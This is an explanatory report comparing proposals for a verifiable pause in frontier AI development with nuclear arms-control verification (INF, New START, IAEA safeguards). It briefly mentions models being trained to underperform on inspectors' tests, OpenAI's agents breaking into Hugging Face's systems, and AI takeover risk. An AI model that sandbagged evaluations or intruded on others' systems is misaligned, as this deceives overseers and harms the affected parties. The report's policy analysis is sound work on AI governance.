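# Verifying a Pause in AI Development Before Recursive Self-Improvement, Compared with Nuclear Arms Control

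## What would a verifiable option to pause AI development be?

A verifiable option to pause AI development would be a set of institutions and technical tools that let the companies and governments building the most capable AI systems stop work together and check that the others had stopped. Its supporters want it ready before anyone decides to use it. They fear that AI systems may become able to design and build their own successors so quickly that people have little time to check each new one. The idea gained prominence in June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that its own AI was doing a growing share of its AI research and called for such an option to exist. Anthropic cited the precedent of nuclear arms control, in which rival states have accepted limits on weapons partly because each could check that the others were complying.

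A government can want the option to pause AI development without wanting a pause. It might think a pause in 2026 unnecessary or even harmful and still pay for the means to carry one out, much as it pays for vaccine factories between epidemics.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what should come next. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer passes trillions of words through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. A later phase uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts,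 and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks.

Developers do all of this on specialised chips in data centres, and they measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For a network that uses every parameter in every prediction, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days.

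By that arithmetic, a developer needs a great many chips at once, which is why so much thinking about verification starts with them. But the same chips can switch between training a model and serving customers within a day, and reinforcement learning itself consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded. As researchers find better methods, a given level of capability also needs less compute, so a fixed limit on FLOP restrains capability less each year.

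### AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own, more capable successors with little or no human work. The term often gets attached to something milder, which is already happening: researchers use AI to write code and run experiments, and so produce the next model sooner. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 text that made the case for a pause option, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark treat these as separate futures. In one, AI does most of the work of development while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. In the other, AI does those things too. (They also describe a third future, in which progress stalls, and think it unlikely.)

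The difference matters because the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the pace of the whole, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the research work ten times faster, while people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes about 3.6 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10)), and even infinitely fast AI could make it no more than five times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. Full recursive self-improvement would remove the human share of the work, so the pace would depend on available compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Faults in a model's behaviour, which are rare today, could also compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

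An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is close to the boundary. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

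In late 2026 the evidence suggested that AI was still assisting people with AI research, though people were doing a shrinking share of the work. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "led" about 26 percent of its research and development work, up from almost none in February, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. "Led" means that Claude carried out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic used a version of Claude to grade the work, had people check the grades afterwards, and reported no case in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

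METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, made an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace in November after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

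Other findings suggest more caution. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, whose central estimate was just under two. Given how wide METR's range is, the two assessments hardly contradict each other. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real gains, and that staff used the models mostly as assistants. Anthropic's test of research judgement also gave mixed results. When a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a second Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the next step proposed by Anthropic's best model 64 percent of the time, but when the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about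 20 percent of the time. Together, these findings support a substantial speed-up of human research much better than they support any date for recursive self-improvement.

The public has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Checking whether a laboratory has stopped may be simpler than measuring how fast it is moving. But Anthropic had invited METR in, while inspectors under a pause agreement would have to check rivals with reasons to hide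 things.

### The June 2026 proposal

Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow frontier AI development, or halt it for a time, so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) can keep up. They do not call for an immediate halt. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, is to help build the systems that would make a slowdown or pause credible.

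Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and nobody can test the second condition until the first is met. If three laboratories all sincerely held this position but could not see whether the others had stopped, all three would carry on. Verification takes up so much of the argument because their good faith changes nothing until they can check on each other.

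A company could stop immediately on its own, but Anthropic objects that this would mostly change who leads. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They said that a laboratory that slows alone falls behind less cautious rivals, so laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at the same time. Anthropic says a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, with prior agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

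Favaro and Clark give three reasons why verifying a pause is harder than counting missile silos. The first is that a training run is easier to conceal. A silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it during construction. A data centre is also large and visible, but from the street it looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

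Second, the inputs (chips, electricity and engineers) have many legitimate uses, so having them proves nothing about intent. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a pause would be unenforceable without monitoring of the supply chain, so chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part. He also points out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's discussion, a strange omission from a plan that depends on several countries stopping together.

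The last reason is the reward for cheating, since whoever continues in secret while the others pause could take the lead. How much this matters depends on whether AI progress compounds, which is disputed. If it does, a few months of hidden work might be worth a great deal. The cheater would gain only a somewhat better product, and risk a scandal, if progress runs into bottlenecks instead.

### Detectability and verifiability

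Anthropic says that even the *detectability* of violations, which it calls a lower standard than verifiability, is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. A violation is detectable if it leaves signs that an outsider could notice, such as an unexplained power line or an employee who talks. Verification methods go further and give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. If violations are only detectable, a party that sees no signs of one can be less sure that none has occurred.

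Monitoring that can detect violations may still give little assurance that none are occurring, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one government puts the chance that another is cheating at one in five, and its monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring would expose half of all violations, a year without an alarm lowers that estimate only to about 11 percent. If it would expose 95 percent, the estimate falls to about 1 percent. A government deciding whether to hold back its own laboratories needs this second level of reassurance more than it needs to catch an occasional violation.

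### Why the option would have to come first

Favaro and Clark mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. They write that the infrastructure and trust behind such verification regimes took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long."

In the feedback loop that 80,000 Hours describes, each generation of models does more of the work on the next, so the next arrives sooner and leaves less time to establish that it is safe. If one generation took twelve months and each later one took two-thirds as long as its predecessor, the following three would take eight months, a little over five, and about three and a half. If this pattern continued forever, all the generations together would take three years. Shortages of chips, power or data would presumably end the pattern long before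 that. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the coming twelve months, though Infobae notes that it had little confidence in this conclusion. An inspectorate that takes three years to set up is of little use if governments start only when the acceleration is already obvious. Rachel Steratore, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that the time to prepare is now.

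Terms are also easier to negotiate before a crisis, when no party knows for certain who will be ahead when the pause begins and each therefore has some interest in fair rules. Once one laboratory is visibly pulling ahead, it has more to lose by stopping, and its rivals have cause to suspect any terms it offers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states could already verify limits by placing human inspectors inside laboratories, without waiting years for tamper-proof monitoring technology, and that they lack the political will to do so. Even so, building this option would require governments to recruit the inspectors and negotiate their access.

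The Internet Governance Project (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that reliable detection would achieve little because complying governments could not force a large, powerful state to stop cheating, and that a pause that did work would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. The point about force is right, but parties to a pause can respond without force by resuming their own work. That threat has some deterrent value if they would learn of the cheating early enough. The surveillance is a real drawback, and it counts against treating the option as a precaution with few downsides.

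Others doubt Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the proposal as short on specifics and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who does not think it is a genuine call to slow down and rates the chance of a slowdown at zero. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before it published the proposal. The filing is a reason to discount the company's claims about its own technology, but it has less bearing on whether verification is possible, which others can examine independently.

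In June, Anthropic promised to convene policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies over the following months and to publish the results. At the start of December 2026, it did not appear to have published any. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes that developers can build it safely, but he still wants the industry to slow down. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic would go first by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

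## What forms of pause have been proposed?

Anthropic's June proposal did not specify exactly what developers would stop doing. Others have proposed specific designs, which range from a duty to report large training runs to a worldwide ban, for decades if necessary, on both large-scale training and the research that makes AI more capable. Before any of these designs appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) later proposed the same limit for the whole world, with no fixed end, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so newer proposals define the limit in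 other ways.

### Training, capability and research

An agreement could limit training, capability or research. These overlap in practice, but they make very different demands on inspectors.

A training cap limits the FLOP that a developer may use to train any one model. Compute is a physical quantity (the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they run), so inspectors who know where the chips are can calculate an upper bound on the compute used without assessing the resulting model's capabilities. To verify compliance, they would have to find every large cluster of chips, determine what each one is running, and check that no developer has split one forbidden run into several permitted ones.

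A full capability halt is much wider than a limit on training because it forbids improvement by any route. Without any further training, a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each question or by writing better software around it. Inspectors could test a company's models, including unreleased ones, but the company might then train them to do badly on the tests. Alternatively, the agreement could reserve all chips for serving customers, so that developers have no chips for training better models. Inspectors would then only have to establish that no chip is being used for training, and nobody would have to argue about how much training is too much.

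A research ban has to restrict what researchers work on and the ideas they develop. A researcher can work out a better training method with a handful of chips, without a large cluster or power line that an outsider could notice. Inspectors would therefore depend on interviews, informants and intelligence work. They would also have to decide which research the ban covers, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

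### Reporting rules and limits within one country

The mildest proposal is for developers to declare large training runs without any cap on their size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that states begin with transparency and confidence-building measures like this and work up to a full halt as political will grows. Declarations alone would not slow development, but they would give governments practice in inspection and a record of what normal development looks like. Developers would have less reason to hide runs that were legal, though they might still hide some to keep their plans from competitors. To check that the list of runs was complete, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, as they would under a cap.

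AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) goes further and makes four proposals. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) ends in disaster. It calls the proposals tentative and wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking for the tools to pace AI development.

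The simplest proposal would have the US government require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave any other chips idle. Companies could still earn money but could not train a frontier model. The group regards this as a stopgap and notes that companies could generate data during the pause for later training, and that their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

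A more durable rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would mostly check that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used this share for capability work would fund that work alone, while every competitor could use the results. Publication could also make the safety work less useful, because companies would hesitate to experiment on their best models if this revealed how the models work. The safety share would therefore start at about 5 percent, small enough to tolerate even if companies misused all of it, and researchers could ask the auditors for exemptions. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy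 AI-generated data from outside, since a friendly customer could otherwise generate training data for them.

Another option is to restrict AI research and development to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research only slightly if progress is steady, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful as a new one, but it would slow research a lot if each generation of models speeds up the next. For this reason, the group hopes that people who doubt rapid recursive self-improvement could accept the rule. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it is doing AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do with some trial and error.

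The group would most like to see a ceiling on risk, if anyone could run it well. Independent assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate how likely a company's work over the coming period is to end in an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would hold each company below, say, 1 percent a month. The group derives this figure from an example with three frontier companies, in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of takeover and the ceiling lowers it to around 40 percent. The arithmetic roughly works, since three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month reach a combined risk of about 42 percent after a year and a half. But if pacing stretched the same stage of development to two and a half years, the combined risk would reach 60 percent, so the monthly ceiling has to fall as development slows. It is also unclear who could produce such estimates.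 METR's report on risks at frontier companies, which the group cites as the nearest thing that exists, gives none, and companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A government could also use a vague risk score to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share of compute that applies to everyone.

All four options bind only American companies. The group believes the government could impose some version of them immediately, using auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties, without new hardware. But these pauses could not last long. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the American frontier, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain only around six months. Both figures are rough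 guesses, but neither allows a long pause.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a plan under which companies would shift resources away from the riskiest research and continue the rest. This is also pacing rather than a halt. Inspectors would find the plan hard to enforce because someone has to decide which projects are riskiest, and a company that wants to continue one of them has an incentive to describe it as something else.

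### Plan A

In July 2026, a month before its domestic proposals, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which sets out a far more ambitious global scheme called Plan A. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher) and four colleagues wrote it as a year-by-year story about what governments ought to do, and they state that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

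In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, when developers are on course to reach superintelligence in 2030. Both countries declare their compute. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the whole world then halts new training runs, probably with equipment that limits chips to inference, while negotiators settle the details. Training later resumes more slowly under "total research transparency". Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but data centres that serve customers stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about everything except the weights, which a covert project could run if they were released.

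In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability in step until about 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task. They then almost completely stop further gains in AI's cognitive abilities, while vast numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment in closely guarded data centres. In about 2040, if the results are convincing, people hand some powers of government to AI systems and restart development towards superintelligence. Otherwise, the pause continues.

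Inspectors would therefore have three different jobs in a little over ten years. During the opening halt, they would check that nobody is training anything. In the years of slow progress, they would check that the published record of each training run matches what the chips did. From 2035, they would have to recognise a model that is better than the best human experts, which depends more on testing and judgement than on counting.

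Plan A requires each side to know where the other's chips are. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the plan, describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and power use, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Plan A's timetable depends heavily on the second estimate, because it determines how long the deal can safely last.

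Kokotajlo's team calls a complete shutdown of AI progress Plan S. The team has some sympathy for it but has two main worries. The first is that treaties end (the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two), and the race might then resume in worse conditions. The second is that a covert project would become more dangerous the longer everyone else paused. Under Plan A, governments could let the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden one. The team says that people who expect a deal to be stable, and who see little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on, should prefer Plan S. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on how well verification works, since a government confident of finding covert projects would have less reason to keep advancing AI.

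Under Plan A, developers would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it collapsed they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. To reduce this risk, the plan would make the new chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each country's data centres would be within easy reach of the other's army. The owner would destroy its chips before letting a rival take them. Remote kill switches are another possibility.

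Tom Davidson doubts this is good enough. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the plan stops software just short of an explosion while adding the hardware that would make the explosion far faster. He would rather let algorithms improve and restrict new data centres, because if the deal then failed, a racing country would still need years to build them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but replies that people can destroy chips and can't uninvent an algorithm, and that a safe way of building AI might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one. Davidson's version does have a clear advantage for verification, because inspectors can spot a new building more easily than a forbidden workload.

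### A treaty against large training runs and capability research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty, with definitions and commentary. Its limits on training are:

- States ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
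- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance and go ahead under monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- States ban further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10²³ FLOP.

The model described earlier in this report, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, would exceed the main limit sixfold. Several real models would also exceed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can say in advance at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they want to leave a margin in case algorithms improve. The separate limit on post-training deals with the dozens of larger models that already exist. Many of them are public, so a treaty cannot recall them, but it can limit how much people improve them.

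A developer who wanted to train in the monitored band would hand over the code, give access to the data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. A technical body set up under the treaty could stop a run that showed worrying results. It could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medicine.

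The rules on chips apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). Within 120 days, every state would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared sites and submit a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had watched someone destroy them. Sites would have to be few enough to monitor, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours of an international airport. Owners could keep smaller groups of chips elsewhere, as long as they did not link them together or move them between sites to avoid monitoring.

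The cluster size that triggers inspection follows from the limits on training. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone cheating with a cluster just below that size could do a forbidden run only very slowly.

That protection would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years the same 16 chips could complete today's forbidden run in a week. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

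The draft therefore pairs its limits on chips with a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so states could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also watch the permitted training runs for methods that are not on the approved list, since a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research. They would not catch a discovery that was used only at a hidden site.

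The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council, each with a veto, and would use benefits, export controls and sanctions to press other states to join. The halt could last for decades. People could keep using existing models throughout, and the draft does not require anyone to destroy working chips. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving these chips intact makes a breakout faster than in a world without AI chips, but they accept that risk to get a treaty that states might sign.

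### What each design asks of inspectors

| Design | What stops | Who must comply | Duration | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | Nothing | States that join | Open-ended | The list of large training runs is complete |
| All compute to customers | Frontier training | US companies | A short stopgap | Chips serve outside customers and do nothing else |
| 70 percent customers, 25 percent safety | Most capability work | US companies | About a year, unless China slows too | How companies divide their compute, and whether they publish the safety work |
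| Older models only | Use of the newest models in AI research | US companies | About a year, unless China slows too | Which model did which work |
| Risk ceiling | Work above the permitted risk | US companies | About a year, unless China slows too | How dangerous a company's plans are |
| Plan A | All new training at first; from about 2035, gains beyond top-expert level | The US and China, then other states | 2029 to about 2040, or longer | Where nearly all chips are, whether published records are true, how capable models are |
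| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and capability research | The US, China and as many states as possible | Possibly decades | Where every sizeable cluster is, what it computes, what researchers are working on |

A government can restrain its own companies for a year by sending in auditors and threatening executives with prosecution. It can't do this to a rival state, which can tamper with equipment in its own buildings and order its staff to lie. The AI Futures Project expects international versions of its proposed domestic rules to need more robust tools, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips. If governments wanted an international halt before such tools were ready, it says, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips.

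### Objections to pausing at all

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it. Alexander largely accepts this reasoning, writing in Astral Codex Ten that his case fails if AI is only going to produce some useful gadgets in the 2040s. The objection is strongest against proposals that would halt development on a fixed date regardless of what AI can do by then. It is weaker against a rule like the nine-month delay, which imposes little burden if progress is slow, and weaker still against building a pause option and leaving it unused.

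Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country because they fear that rivals would overtake anyone who paused alone. Anthropic shares this fear. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could safely slow down alone for a while, because Chinese developers would have less to copy and the United States could speed up again if China drew level. American laboratories are also poorly protected against theft by foreign states, so if they race ahead, China may steal the result. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead. This could work, but it assumes that companies would use the time to fix their security and that a government would notice a rival's progress soon enough to react.

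A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues accept this as a real drawback of their treaty. Kokotajlo, who told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", denies that Plan A would feel slow. In his scenario, expert-level AI brings economic growth of about 85 percent a year by the early 2030s, and governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year. He also expects that existing models, with no further progress, would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. The growth figures are far outside historical experience and come from the group's own model. But his reply is somewhat persuasive even without them, because the critics who expect the largest benefits from AI are usually those who expect it to become very powerful, and so have the most reason to take its dangers seriously. Alexander adds that AI might help prevent nuclear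 war or engineered pandemics, so a long enough pause would eventually reduce safety more than it improved it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a pause could give governments too much power. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would decide which algorithms are safe and who may use how much compute, and the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether a president with dictatorial ambitions could abuse that. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A is one of the best defences against an AI dictatorship. He argued that a six-month lead could become total dominance in a runaway race, but that a slower pace would let others catch up. Published training records, he added, would make it much harder to build AI that is secretly loyal to its owner. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They admit that governments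 could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, and suggest multilateral control and narrowly defined powers as safeguards.

Both replies are fairly persuasive as comparisons between a pause and a race to superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with several companies at similar levels, would compare a pause with a much less alarming future. To that person, a register of every large group of chips and a list of people whose research the state must watch would create new powers without a comparable danger to justify them.

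## What makes nuclear arms control verifiable?

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require states to register their chips, by serial number where possible, and give notice before moving them. States have followed similar rules for nuclear weapons for decades, in two settings. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to limit their missiles and inspected each other to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, to make sure none of their civilian nuclear material goes into a bomb.

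### How the superpowers counted missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first agreements, the SALT I accords of 1972, by national technical means alone, chiefly satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Moscow rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Satellites could count fixed silos well enough, but in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that crews could hide and move quickly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished the SS-20 and all other American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check this, the two sides sent inspectors to each other's bases for the first time. START in 1991 and New START in 2010 extended inspections to long-range missiles.

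Verification began with each side declaring what it had. When they signed the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of everything it covered, and they updated the lists every six months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet* (1987). A detailed list is much harder to fake than a total. If Russia declared 12 missiles at one base and inspectors found 14, that single visit would prove the declaration false. To disprove a declared total of 300 missiles, the United States would need to know about most Russian bases.

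Under New START, every long-range missile and heavy bomber also had its own identifying number, according to the U.S. Department of State. If an inspector found a number that was missing from the list, or that belonged at another base, the other side would have to explain it. The numbers also made it harder to hide the loss of one missile by putting another in its place.

Between updates, each side notified the other when something changed. The two countries exchanged more than 2,300 notifications in roughly the first year of New START, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Inspectors could therefore arrive with a current list, and a missile in the wrong place would stand out in satellite pictures.

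Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first visited declared sites to confirm the initial lists. They then watched crews destroy the missiles (2,692 by mid-1991) and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also return to declared or formerly declared sites at short notice. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The work was mostly simple, and inspectors did much of it with tape measures. New START was the first treaty under which inspectors could directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the bumps without seeing the design.

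The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk posed a harder problem. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar rail cars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the factory and watch its gates and perimeter day and night, without going inside. They weighed and measured every rail car large enough to carry a banned missile and used an imaging machine to measure the missile in its canister. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so measuring that stage could reveal a violation.

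Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a canister and look inside. If 50 canisters had left in a year and five of them had held SS-20s, eight random checks would have caught at least one about 60 percent of the time, even without the imaging. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

New START did not have permanent monitors at the gate of Russia's Votkinsk missile plant. According to Baker, the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought the earlier monitors had been expensive and not very useful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the United States tried to restore them and Russia refused. Instead, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before any missile left Votkinsk, so the Americans had time to point their satellites at it.

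Inspectors went only to declared sites. Each side used satellites, radar and spies to look for missiles anywhere else, and the treaties made this easier. They banned jamming the other side's satellites and putting nets over mobile missiles, and START largely banned encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights. Crews sometimes had to open the roofs of buildings so that satellites could photograph what was inside.

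### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors but must accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. The IAEA focuses on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. They are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

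A country first declares its nuclear facilities and hands over their designs. Inspectors compare each building with its plans during and after construction, to make it harder to hide a room. The operator then keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. To check these accounts, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors can't remeasure everything at every visit, so they put seals on containers they have already checked and install cameras nearby. If the seal is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody has opened the container, the old measurement still holds. The seals are hard to counterfeit, and inspectors also check the cameras for signs of tampering. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for particles of nuclear material that the declared work would not explain.

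### How a quantity of plutonium sets the inspection schedule

The IAEA (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, including an allowance for losses during manufacture. The IAEA also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built the necessary plants and made the rest of the bomb. The IAEA uses the conversion time to set a timeliness goal for detecting that material is missing. The last column shows its standard goals, published in 2001.

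| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

In a store of 400 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium as oxide, four missing cans would make up a significant quantity. A state could turn their contents into weapon parts within three weeks, so inspectors have to check the store about once a month. If the same plutonium were still inside spent fuel, the state would first have to extract it, so inspectors could check every three months. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so inspectors can check it once a year.

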